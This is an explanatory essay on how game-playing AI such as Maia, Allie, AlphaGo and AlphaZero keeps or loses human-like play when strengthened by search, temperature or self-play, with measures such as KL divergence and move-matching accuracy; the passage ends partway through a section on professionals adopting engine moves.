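# What survives of human behaviour and intent when a model is optimized beyond imitation

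## Imitation, optimization and what "intent" means in a board game

A computer program can learn a board game by training on a large archive of human games to predict the next move. It then plays roughly as people do, mistakes included. Engines built to win, by contrast, have outplayed the best human chess players for two decades, often with moves that people find strange. Much recent work combines the two approaches by starting with a program that imitates people and making it stronger, either by letting it calculate ahead or by rewarding it for good results. In chess and Go, the East Asian game of surrounding territory, researchers can measure how closely the stronger program still plays like a person.

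This example of the problem uses a real chess position and three imaginary programs, whose choices are illustrative. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nd4, White can take the pawn on e5, which Black's knight no longer guards. But Black can answer the capture with 4...Qg5, attacking both the capturing knight and the pawn on g2. If White continues 5.Nxf7, a likely end is 5...Qxg2 6.Rf1 Qxe4+ 7.Be2 Nf3, checkmate. A program that imitates weaker players might well rank the capture first, since the pawn looks free.

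When the same imitator searches several moves ahead, it finds the queen move, rejects the capture and chooses another natural human move, the exchange of knights on d4. An engine that learned chess only by playing itself might instead push a pawn to c3. This is also sound, because if Black then trades knights, White's queen recaptures and threatens mate on f7.

All three programs have the same objective, to win the game, but two of them have departed from the imitator's most likely move. Whether they have also departed from what a person wants depends on what we mean by "wants".

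A program can depart from an imitator without departing from people. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) examined positions from elite online games in which a human-trained program's favourite move was at least a pawn worse than the best alternative, according to an engine. Players rated above 2800 avoided that move 69% of the time, so calculation brings a program closer to strong players in such positions.

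### Policies, values and ways of getting stronger

Computer chess researchers have traditionally tried to find the move a player should make. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tried instead to predict the move a human will make. The answer in both cases is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible move a probability in a given position. A *human policy* is trained only to predict the moves people made; the Maia chess models are the best-known examples. Researchers call this training imitation learning. It doesn't reward good moves, so the policy gives a common blunder a high probability.

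*Value* is an estimate of how well a position or move will turn out for the player. In chess, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The estimate depends on who plays the rest of the game. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, using 500,000 positions from online games. They changed one move in each and let a human policy finish the game for both sides. For players rated 800, the move judged best assuming human play afterwards won over 2% more often than the choice of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, which assumes perfect play. For players rated 2400, the advantage was only about 0.3%. The best move in theory may therefore be the wrong one to recommend to a person who must finish the game without help.

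*Search* means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. The most common method in this research is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It explores one line of play at a time, favouring moves that have turned out well so far, that the policy gives a high probability, and that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it estimates the position's value and uses the result to update its estimates for every move along the line. After many explorations, it chooses a move according to how often it explored each one. Because the policy steers the search, a search guided by a policy with human habits can choose quite different moves from one guided by an engine's policy.

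*Reinforcement learning* (RL) changes the policy itself by raising the probability of actions that led to reward. In *self-play*, the model produces its training games by playing itself. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The network starts with random settings and learns without human games. It plays itself with the help of MCTS, then learns to predict the moves that the search favoured and the result of the game. This makes the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

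Playing strength is commonly measured in *Elo*, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other. A player rated 100 Elo higher is expected to take about 64% of the available points, and one rated 400 higher about 91%. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported that players on Lichess, the free site that supplies most of the human games in this field, averaged 1525 on a closely related scale, with a tenth above 2000. Ratings from different pools of opponents aren't directly comparable. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) cites a program rated 2895 against people online and 2299 in a tournament of engines. Greater skill at isolated tactics also doesn't guarantee better results in whole games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a model on chess puzzles alone, it solved more puzzles but lost roughly 260 Elo.

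To express how far a stronger program has strayed from people, researchers need a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For policies P and Q in one position it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

where the sum runs over the legal moves a. Suppose that people in the opening position consider only two moves, and that 60% take the pawn while 40% exchange knights. A strengthened policy takes the pawn 10% of the time and exchanges knights 90% of the time. With the people as P, the divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. With the strengthened policy as P, it is about 0.55. Reduce the policy's chance of taking the pawn to 1% and the two figures become 2.09 and 0.86. As that chance approaches zero, the figure with people first grows without limit, while the other never passes 0.92.

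Because of this asymmetry, the order of the two policies changes what a KL penalty discourages. Miłosz and colleagues call the divergence *forward KL* when the fixed reference comes first and *reverse KL* when the policy in training comes first. A forward KL penalty strongly discourages the policy from abandoning any move the reference favours. A reverse KL penalty lets the policy settle on one favoured move, but strongly discourages it from adopting moves the reference almost never plays. The fixed reference in such a penalty is the *anchor*, usually a human policy. The *anchor weight*, written λ, sets the strength of the penalty. Large values hold the policy near the anchor, and small ones let value or reward determine its moves.

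### Two measures of likeness to people

*Move-matching accuracy* is the share of recorded human moves that a policy ranks first. *Negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which some papers call cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the move the person made, averaged over positions. Lower is better: a move given a probability of 60% has an NLL of 0.51, and a move given 1% has an NLL of 4.61. In the two-move position, where 60% of people take the pawn, the measures are as follows.

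| Policy | Takes pawn | Exchanges knights | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model of these people | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Overconfident imitator | 99% | 1% | 60% | 1.85 |
| Strengthened policy | 10% | 90% | 40% | 1.42 |

Even the perfect model misses 40% of the moves, because people disagree about which move to play. For the same reason, its NLL of 0.67 is the lowest possible. The overconfident imitator has the same accuracy but nearly three times the NLL. The strengthened policy's NLL is 0.75 above the minimum, and that difference is exactly KL(people ‖ policy). Over a fixed set of games, NLL is therefore this divergence plus a constant that reflects how much people disagree.

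Human players often choose different moves in the same position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point out that the choice varies with skill, so one prediction per position can't fit everyone. Microsoft's *Project Maia* page notes that even the same person may choose differently when they meet a position again. The human policy in *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) ranked the player's move first 55.23% of the time and in its top five 90.95% of the time, so when its first choice was wrong, the player's move was usually among its next four. Some of the apparent disagreement goes away with more information. Adding the previous 20 moves raised the model's accuracy by 5.24 percentage points, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.38. The maximum possible accuracy is hard to establish because most positions occur only once, so nobody can count how often people would choose each move.

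The best model in the *Chessformer* tests matched 57.1% of human moves, up from 55.9% for the previous leader and 51.6% for the original Maia models on the same positions. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, versions of Stockfish matched 33–41% of human moves, Leela 46% and Maia almost 53%. Engines with no human training match that many partly because many positions have one obvious good move, such as recapturing a piece. Only seven points separated Leela, the best self-play network, from Maia, the best imitator, so even a one-point gain is a fair share of the gap.

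A small change in accuracy can also accompany a large change in play. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added a modest amount of search to a Maia model. Its accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated around 1900 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, and the model with search scored 88% against the one without. Averages don't reflect this difference in play because they count every move equally. Carlson makes the same point about NLL, noting that one unlikely tactical error can decide a game between strong players. In a game that begins with the trap above, two programs could differ on only one move and still get opposite results.

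### Aim, plan and manner

"Intent" can mean at least three things in a board game. The *aim* is the result a player wants. The *plan* is the idea that connects a series of moves, such as an attack on the king or a trade into a winning endgame. The *manner* is how the player tends to play, including favourite openings, a preference for quiet or sharp positions, and typical mistakes.

The rules set the same aim for every player in the archive, which is to win, and self-play rewards the program for winning too. People also have other reasons to play, and in very fast games many care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves, which is why McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left the fastest games out.

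Earlier moves help predict what a person will play next, even though a perfect player needs only a full description of the current position, including castling rights and repetitions. Monroe and colleagues found that their model's accuracy rose substantially when it also received the seven preceding positions, with no significant gain from going further back. They suggest that players form plans and reveal weaknesses that make later choices easier to predict. Opening habits and a bad mood after a blunder would also make earlier positions informative, so the gain doesn't measure planning alone.

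Inferring a plan from a single move is harder. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) notes that an engine's evaluation identifies the preferred move but not the chess ideas behind it. Its method compares two candidate moves and looks for what becomes true after one but not the other. The paper tests whether those ideas separate good positions from bad ones, which does not show that they are the engine's own reasoning.

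The evidence for manner is more direct. Carlson gave a model a short numerical profile of each player. Among players rated above 2500, this lowered NLL only slightly, from 1.070 to 1.066, and left accuracy at 62.8%. The profile shifted probability among the candidate moves but hardly ever changed which one ranked first, which fits Carlson's description of style as "a preference among reasonable moves".

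In the opening position, the human policy, the same policy with search, and the self-play engine share the aim of winning. They differ in plan and perhaps in manner, but their different moves are not evidence of different aims.

Board games can reveal only so much about intent, because every player and every program has the same aim. No archive of chess moves contains a policy that kept human habits but lost the human aim. Chess and Go give direct evidence about manner and, with more interpretation, about plans, but their evidence about aims is indirect. They show how much behaviour changes when a policy is optimized towards an undisputed goal. If behaviour changes a lot while the goal stays the same, unfamiliar behaviour alone can't establish an unfamiliar aim.

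### Why researchers use chess and Go

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg set three requirements for a model system, a simple setting that stands in for harder ones. Machines must already surpass people at the task, so that a program's weakness doesn't limit which people it can match. There must be a large record of individual decisions in their context. The decisions must come from people with a wide range of skill. Chess meets all three requirements. Engines were clearly superhuman by 2005, people played over a billion games online in 2019 alone, and ratings place each player on a scale from beginner to world champion. Narayanan and colleagues add that models of human play are now good enough to simulate how a person would continue after a given move.

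Results from Go suggest that the findings are not specific to chess. Jacob and colleagues trained a policy to imitate human play on roughly 73,000 professional Go games, and it matched 57.8% of the moves in later games. KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine, matched between 35% and 43%, depending on the version.

Monroe and colleagues want systems that are both strong and intelligible enough to teach people and work with them. Chess engines are strong, but even experts find them opaque. Microsoft hopes to apply the lessons in other domains, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg mention medicine, law, hiring and lending. A chess program can list every legal move and compute either KL divergence exactly, but this convenience will not carry over so easily. Miłosz and colleagues note that forward KL takes a lot of computation for a language model, because it needs the reference model's probability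 for every item in the vocabulary at every step.

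## What imitation alone captures and where it stops

To train a human policy, researchers give a network a position from a recorded game, and the network assigns each move a probability. They then adjust the network to make the move the person played more probable, and repeat this over hundreds of millions of positions. This lowers the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the human moves but doesn't reward good moves. Even so, the resulting policy can play better than the people it imitates, or several hundred rating points worse, depending largely on how strong those people are.

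### Telling the network whom to imitate

Players of different skill choose different moves, so the network needs some indication of the player's strength. For the original Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games apiece. Each network did best on players at or slightly above its own level. Maia 1100's move-matching accuracy peaked at 50.8% on players in the 1200s, and Maia 1900's peaked at 52.9% on its own band. Weakened engines don't specialize like this. Even a version of Stockfish that looked only one move ahead matched strong players more often than weak ones.

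Weak players' mistakes are partly predictable, so a network can specialize in 1100-rated play. It could not if weak players were simply strong players who blundered at random. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) describes a position where White can push a pawn to b6, which attacks the queen but gives up most of a large advantage, or capture on a6, which is decisive. The networks for ratings of 1100 to 1400 predict the push, and those for 1500 and above predict the capture. Even when people make terrible blunders, Maia predicts the exact mistake about a quarter of the time.

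Separate networks can also disagree for no good reason, so that a position seems to fool players rated 1300 and 1500 but not those rated 1400. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives each player's rating band, with everyone above 2000 in a single band. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in about 1% of positions for the original Maias and 27% for Maia-2. Changing the player's own rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's altered it in at most 6%.

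Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treated a chess game as a kind of text. Their program, Allie, is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it reads the moves so far and predicts the next one. It represents a rating as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for play at 500 and one for play at 3000. For a player rated k, the blend is

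e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

so a rating of 1750 is an even mixture. Maia-3, the human policy in *Chessformer*, uses the same device with endpoints of 0 and 5000. A user can therefore request a rating at which few people have ever played, although the network won't necessarily play at that level.

### What raised the accuracy

The fairest comparison uses the Allie test set, 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022. The set excludes opening moves and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Monroe and colleagues give these results for networks without search. For the original Maia, the test uses whichever of the nine networks is closest to the player's rating.

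| Policy | Parameters | Training games | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 92 million in nine networks | Blitz and slower | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 23 million | Rapid | 52.0% |
| Allie (2024) | 355 million | Blitz | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 79 million | Blitz | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model that OpenAI never designed to play chess, scored 53.7% on the same positions, ahead of both early Maias.

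Maia-2 leads Maia by 0.4 points on the Allie test, whereas Tang and colleagues reported a lead of 1.9 points on Maia's own test positions. Part of the discrepancy arises because they averaged over three groups of players and compared Maia-2 with one fixed Maia network at a time. Using the best Maia network for each group instead raises Maia's average from 51.4% to 52.4% and cuts Maia-2's lead to 0.8 points. Maia-2 may also score lower on the Allie test because it was trained on rapid games, which give each player more time. Tang and colleagues attribute 73% of their gain to the new design and 27% to extra data. But the new design also allowed training on games between unequal opponents, which the old one left out, so the 73% doesn't come from architecture alone.

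Allie combined a different network with the full record of moves and 91 million blitz games. When Zhang, Jacob and colleagues halved the number of games, accuracy fell by 1.0 point. A network with 124 million parameters was 1.2 points less accurate than the full one, but a network with 774 million was only 0.3 points more accurate. They concluded that the supply of human games was the main constraint.

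Maia-3 then predicted human moves more accurately than Allie with less than a quarter of the parameters. It was trained on two and a half years of games, compared with one for Allie, so the extra data may have helped, but the design also mattered. Chessformer treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and adjusts how strongly the squares influence one another depending on the position. In a version with 5 million parameters, replacing this mechanism with a standard one lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and removing the earlier positions lowered it by 1.4. Increasing the network from 5 million to 79 million parameters raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Even without earlier positions, the small version scored 54.0%, two points more than the much larger Maia-2.

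These gains are uneven. At low and middle ratings, accuracy levels off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weaker players choose moves for simple reasons but inconsistently, which leaves little more for a better network to learn. Stronger players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to reproduce. Increasing a network's size therefore helps several times more with strong players than with weak ones. Maia-3 has its largest lead over earlier networks without search, up to five points, on very strong play.

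### Why an imitator can beat the people it copies

Maia's developers noticed early on that each network played above the level of its training games. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compared playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

Suppose that 40% of players find the right move in some position and the other 60% divide evenly among six mistakes. The right move is still the most common choice, so a program that always plays the move players are most likely to choose will get this position right every time, even though most players get it wrong.

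*Temperature*, written τ, controls how far a program goes in this direction. It raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the program plays the right move 40% of the time, just as people do. At τ = 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and as τ approaches zero the share approaches 100%. CSSLab's *Maia-3*, the public release of the network, has a temperature setting, where 0 means always choosing the most likely move.

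Lowering the temperature makes the program stronger but doesn't change which move ranks first, so move-matching accuracy stays the same. NLL does change, because at a very low temperature the program becomes the overconfident imitator described earlier.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this makes a program better than every one of its teachers. Suppose that k players contribute equally to the data and the network learns to imitate the mixture perfectly. Its policy is then the average of theirs, and because expected reward is a weighted sum of move probabilities, its reward R is an average too:

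R(mixture) = (1/k) · Σ R(player i) ≤ max R(player i)

At temperature 1, a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher. Near temperature zero, it plays the group's most popular move. It then beats the best teacher exactly when those moves score higher on average than that teacher's own. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that this happens with a single expert who makes random errors. It also happens with a group in which each member is expert in some positions and chooses randomly in the rest.

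To test the idea, they trained transformers with 50 million parameters on the text of Lichess games, without showing them a board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. To rate the models, they had each one play 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, but neither beat its cap at temperature 1. The model capped at 1500 didn't beat its cap at any temperature.

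The improvement came mostly from a few positions. In games played by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. In common positions, the players in that dataset chose from a narrower range of moves than those in the other two. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 with random errors added, but a player rated 1500 may lack knowledge that a majority vote among equally strong players can't supply. The evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes from three datasets, and from positions that people reached often enough to count, mostly openings and endgames. The two successful models also finished at about the same rating. A small network that reads only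 text might be unable to get far past 1500 whatever games it trains on, which would produce much the same pattern.

The vote also depends on people making different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts in an invented world. At temperature zero, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. But the researchers had made the experts' errors independent, and they note that real people often share misconceptions. If 60% of players take the pawn on e5 in the opening trap described earlier, a program imitating them at temperature zero takes it every time. Maia's success at predicting blunders suggests that many chess mistakes are shared, and low temperature preserves those while removing the ones few players make.

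Abreu and colleagues also note that the result about temperature 1 assumes every expert supplies data on the same situations in the same proportions. If experts contribute more data where they know more, the mixture already gives more weight to the right expert, and a plain imitator can outperform every expert. Chess might offer some of this advantage, since players who specialize in an opening presumably supply many of the games that use it.

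In both cases the improvement comes from better use of what people already do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

### Why imitators of strong players fall short

With stronger players the effect reverses. Jacob and colleagues observed that each successive Maia network improves by much less than the players it copies. Maia 1900 plays hundreds of Elo below the 1900-rated players in its training games, except in bullet, where each side has about a minute in total. Networks that imitate top-level Go players also fall short of them, and have reached only a middling expert level on online servers.

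Allie roughly matched the strength of weaker players but fell well short of the strongest, using the same network for both. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues let it play people on Lichess at temperature 1, with its rating set to match each opponent's. It performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated around 2500. One opponent, rated 2038, complained that "the dropped piece seemed to come out of nowhere".

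Rare blunders can cause some of this. If a policy has a 2% chance of a losing blunder on each of 40 moves, it will make at least one in 55% of its games. If a strong player's chance is 0.5% per move, that player will make at least one in 18% of games. The difference of 1.5 percentage points per move would hardly show up in accuracy.

Lowering the temperature should remove mistakes caused by random sampling. When Zhang, Jacob and colleagues set Allie's rating to 2500 and had it always play its most likely move, it performed at 2260 against the same class of opponent. At face value, random sampling accounted for about a third of the original shortfall from 2500. The remaining 240 points must come mainly from positions where the network ranks the wrong move first. Adding a search that runs longer in positions where people would think longer raised Allie's performance to 2528.

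Maia-3's accuracy at predicting moves rises with player rating but falls again above about 2600, even on a test set to which Monroe and colleagues added thousands of games by very strong players. They leave open whether the best players are less predictable or the network models them less well. Few games exist at that level, which probably contributes to the drop. Monroe and colleagues also don't report how strongly Maia-3 plays, so it is unclear whether its better predictions of strong players lead to better moves over a whole game.

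### How much calculation fits into one pass

The usual explanation is that an imitator, unlike a strong player, doesn't calculate. It chooses each move after one *forward pass*, a single run through the network that takes the same amount of computation in every position. A person can spend a minute checking whether a tempting capture loses to a queen move.

Several results support this. When Jacob and colleagues added a small search to the Maia networks, accuracy improved by 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. Allie's search improved its predictions only for players rated 2300 and above. Carlson found that players above 2800 usually avoid the move a human policy rates most likely when that move is a serious mistake. The exception for bullet also fits, because people have little time to calculate there, although Maia's immunity to time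 trouble probably helps it too.

But a network can play very strong chess without any explicit search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion values. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict those values. This is the program mentioned earlier that was rated 2895 against people on Lichess. Memorization can't explain its strength, because almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before.

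That program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest value, so it isn't quite a test of one forward pass. Monroe and colleagues provide a closer test. They trained a Chessformer network to predict the moves that Leela's search had favoured, then let it choose each move in a single pass. It scored 2374 on the tournament scale that put the program by Ruoss and colleagues at 2299. Monroe and colleagues didn't test it against people, but it would very probably beat the 2500-rated players who beat Allie. Allie is larger than both networks, so size doesn't explain the difference in strength.

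A single pass through a network can therefore capture much of what calculation finds. Monroe and colleagues cite research that found signs of learned planning inside one of Leela's networks. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a network finding the long king walk from a famous game by the English grandmaster Nigel Short, but a single chosen position is weak evidence.

A network can't absorb everything from the engine it learns from. With the settings Ruoss and colleagues used to produce their training values, Stockfish rated 2711, about 400 points above the network trained on those values. In their tournament of engines, a Leela network rated 2292 when it chose moves directly and 2858 with a modest search. Search still adds hundreds of points to networks whose training was far more informative than human games.

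Imitators of strong players fall short largely because human games are poor training data for calculation, and only partly for the usual reason given, that a single pass leaves no room for it. A recorded game contains the move a strong player chose, but not the lines that player examined and rejected. The network can learn from these games that experts decline a certain pawn, but it has to infer which details of the position make the pawn a mistake to take. Stockfish's values, by contrast, show how bad each mistake is, including mistakes that strong players almost never make.

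A shortage of games can't be the whole problem either. Maia 1900 learned from 12 million games, the same number as the weaker Maias, which outplayed the players they learned from. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point out that the same number of self-play games is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. Scarcity is a better explanation at the very top of chess and in Go, where Jacob and colleagues had only about 73,000 professional games.

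## What self-play without human data keeps and drops

Self-play solves the shortage of games, since a program can produce as many as its developers can pay for. When a program learns without human games, nothing keeps its policy close to human play, so any resemblance must come from the game itself. The best-known programs of this kind come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which phased out human games.

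### AlphaGo and move 37

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap, began by imitating human players. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it matched 57.0% of the players' moves. They then used RL to train a copy of the network against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and no penalty for departing from human play. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

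Yet AlphaGo's search worked better with the weaker human policy than with the stronger RL policy. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. The value network, which judges positions, worked better when trained on the stronger policy's games than on the human policy's. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 therefore learned to propose moves from human games and to judge positions largely from self-play.

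In March 2016 a larger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game became famous because it broke with convention. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, an estimate from the program's model of human play.

People often play moves that each have a probability of only 1 in 10,000, because a Go position has around 250 legal moves, most of them pointless. If 200 of them each have that probability, a person will choose one of the 200 in 2% of positions. Lee won the fourth game with the help of move 78, to which Google DeepMind assigns the same probability. A very unlikely move can therefore still be human, and these two were unusual because they were also very good.

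Move 37 shows how search can override a policy learned from human games. The policy steered the search towards other moves, but the search also explored some unlikely ones and rated this one highly enough to choose it. The move can't show what a program would do without human games, because AlphaGo had learned from them. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, treats it as a sign that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems, but a single move is limited evidence for that.

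### Starting from the rules alone

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without the human games used for earlier versions. It started with only the rules and learned by the same self-play cycle as Leela. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with a search of 1,600 simulations before each move. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0.

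To find out how much the human games mattered, the researchers trained a network of the same design on amateur games. They then tested it and two versions of AlphaGo Zero on professional games that none of the three had been trained on.

| Network | Training | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | Amateur games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
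| Self-play, 20 blocks | 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

When both used search, the self-play program overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours, though it never predicted professional moves as well. The 5.3-point gap in prediction accuracy is small for two networks with no training games in common. It would probably be larger if the human-trained network had learned from professional games. Jacob and colleagues did train on professional games and got higher accuracy, but on a different test set.

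The last column is the mean squared error, where lower is better. The self-play network apparently predicted the winners of human games better than the human-trained network did. The paper's text puts the human-trained network ahead, but its table shows the reverse. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight when they trained the human-trained network, to stop it memorizing results.

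In DeepMind's own tournament, the larger AlphaGo Zero rated 5185 Elo and the version that beat Lee rated 3739. The most informative opponent was AlphaGo Master, because it used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It rated 4858 and lost a separate match to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. The human start evidently brought no lasting advantage, but it is less clear whether it did harm, because Master also used some handcrafted inputs that AlphaGo Zero did not. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network rated only 3055, so more than 2,000 points of its strength depended on looking ahead.

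*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method, now called AlphaZero, to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Until then, the strongest chess programs had relied on years of tuning specific to chess. Training from random play also worked without DeepMind's resources. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) trained KataGo this way on fewer than 30 graphics processors. In 19 days it became stronger than the final version of Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

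### What self-play found again and what it changed

AlphaGo Zero passed through some recognizably human stages. Three hours into training, it captured stones greedily, as beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death (whether a group of stones can avoid capture), influence and territory. Silver and colleagues also found that it played five *joseki*, standard corner sequences that professionals had developed over generations. They report when each sequence first appeared, but this is weaker evidence of understanding than which sequences it played most often, because a sequence can turn up by chance among millions of games.

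The corner moves that AlphaGo Zero played most often changed during training. At 10 hours, the most common was a weak move. At 47 hours, it was a version of the *3-3 invasion* that professionals also played. In a 3-3 invasion, a player enters a corner the opponent has already claimed, at the point three lines in from both edges. Traditional teaching warned against doing this early, because the invader gets a small territory while the opponent builds a strong wall facing the centre. AlphaGo Zero later switched from the human version to one that professionals hadn't known.

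AlphaGo Zero didn't always learn things in the order people do. Ladders, zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, are among the first things a beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. A person can follow a ladder by repeating one simple step, but it is probably harder for a network that takes in the whole board at once to learn that a single stone in the far corner decides the outcome.

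In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts inside a network that had never seen a human game. They began with concepts that programmers had already expressed as formulas, such as material balance and king safety. At successive stages of training, they tested whether a simple calculation, called a *probe*, could recover each concept from the network's internal activity. Many concepts became recoverable as training went on. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

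The same study compared AlphaZero's openings with the historical record. Early European players nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn, and later generations played a wider range of first moves. AlphaZero started by trying every first move and then narrowed its choice to a few good ones, but it still reached much of the same opening knowledge.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They searched its internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play its search chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of strong human games. Four top grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and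 tried new positions.

All four did better on the new positions. With so few players and puzzles, practice or luck could explain some of the gain, but the result suggests that people can learn part of what self-play adds.

Life and death in Go, and material and king safety in chess, follow from the rules, and any strong player seems to need them. Human players' choice of corner sequences in Go depended more on tradition, and self-play kept only some of the traditional sequences.

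### Does skill make people and engines agree?

If people and engines are both approaching correct play, they should agree more as the people get stronger. In *Improving the Human-Likeness of Game AI's Moves by Combining Multiple Prediction Models*, Ogawa, Hsueh and Ikeda found some support for this in shogi. They sorted games from a popular online site into six groups by rating and trained a Maia-like imitator on each. In every group, the best imitator matched 51–52% of the moves.

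The researchers ran the same test on the policy of DLshogi, an AlphaZero-type program that won the 2022 World Computer Shogi Championship. The policy's accuracy at predicting people's moves rose with the players' ratings, and in the top group, rated 1856 to 2140, it was higher than that of any of the imitators.

The test favoured the engine. Each imitator learned from about 127,000 games, roughly a hundredth as many as each Maia network. Ogawa and colleagues also left out the opening moves, where habit and fashion probably matter most. With more games or the openings included, the imitators might have stayed ahead.

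DLshogi was also a poor model of weaker players, and accuracy alone understates how poor. In the lowest group, it gave the human's move a probability below 1% much more often than the imitator did. Such errors increase NLL the most.

Other evidence supports the shogi result. The larger AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the smaller one and 2.3 points better at predicting professionals' moves, although its network was also twice as deep. Jacob and colleagues found that adding search to a Maia network improved its predictions most for players rated above those it had learned from. As people improve, their moves seem to shift partly toward those that search would produce.

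The agreement is still far from complete. KataGo matched at most 43% of professional moves in the comparison described earlier, well below the human policy's rate. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, trains with engines daily, yet Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that his moves match the AI's choice just over 37% of the time.

Greater skill alone won't make a self-play program play like a person, because many positions have several equally good moves. If a chess position is drawn with best play, a perfect player has no reason to prefer one drawing move to another. A Go program rewarded only for winning gets the same reward whether it wins by half a point or by fifty. Better play removes mistakes but still leaves a choice among sound moves. People make that choice by habit, and engines make it by whatever their training happened to favour. We should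 therefore expect strong people and strong engines to agree much more about which moves to avoid than about which to play. An unfamiliar but sound move does the program no harm in chess or Go, but in Diplomacy, a game of alliances, it may lose the program its allies.

### Professionals moved towards the engines

People have also changed how they play since the engines arrived. In an early sign of this, Fan Hui said in his commentary on an informal game against AlphaGo that he preferred the reply it had predicted to the one he had played.

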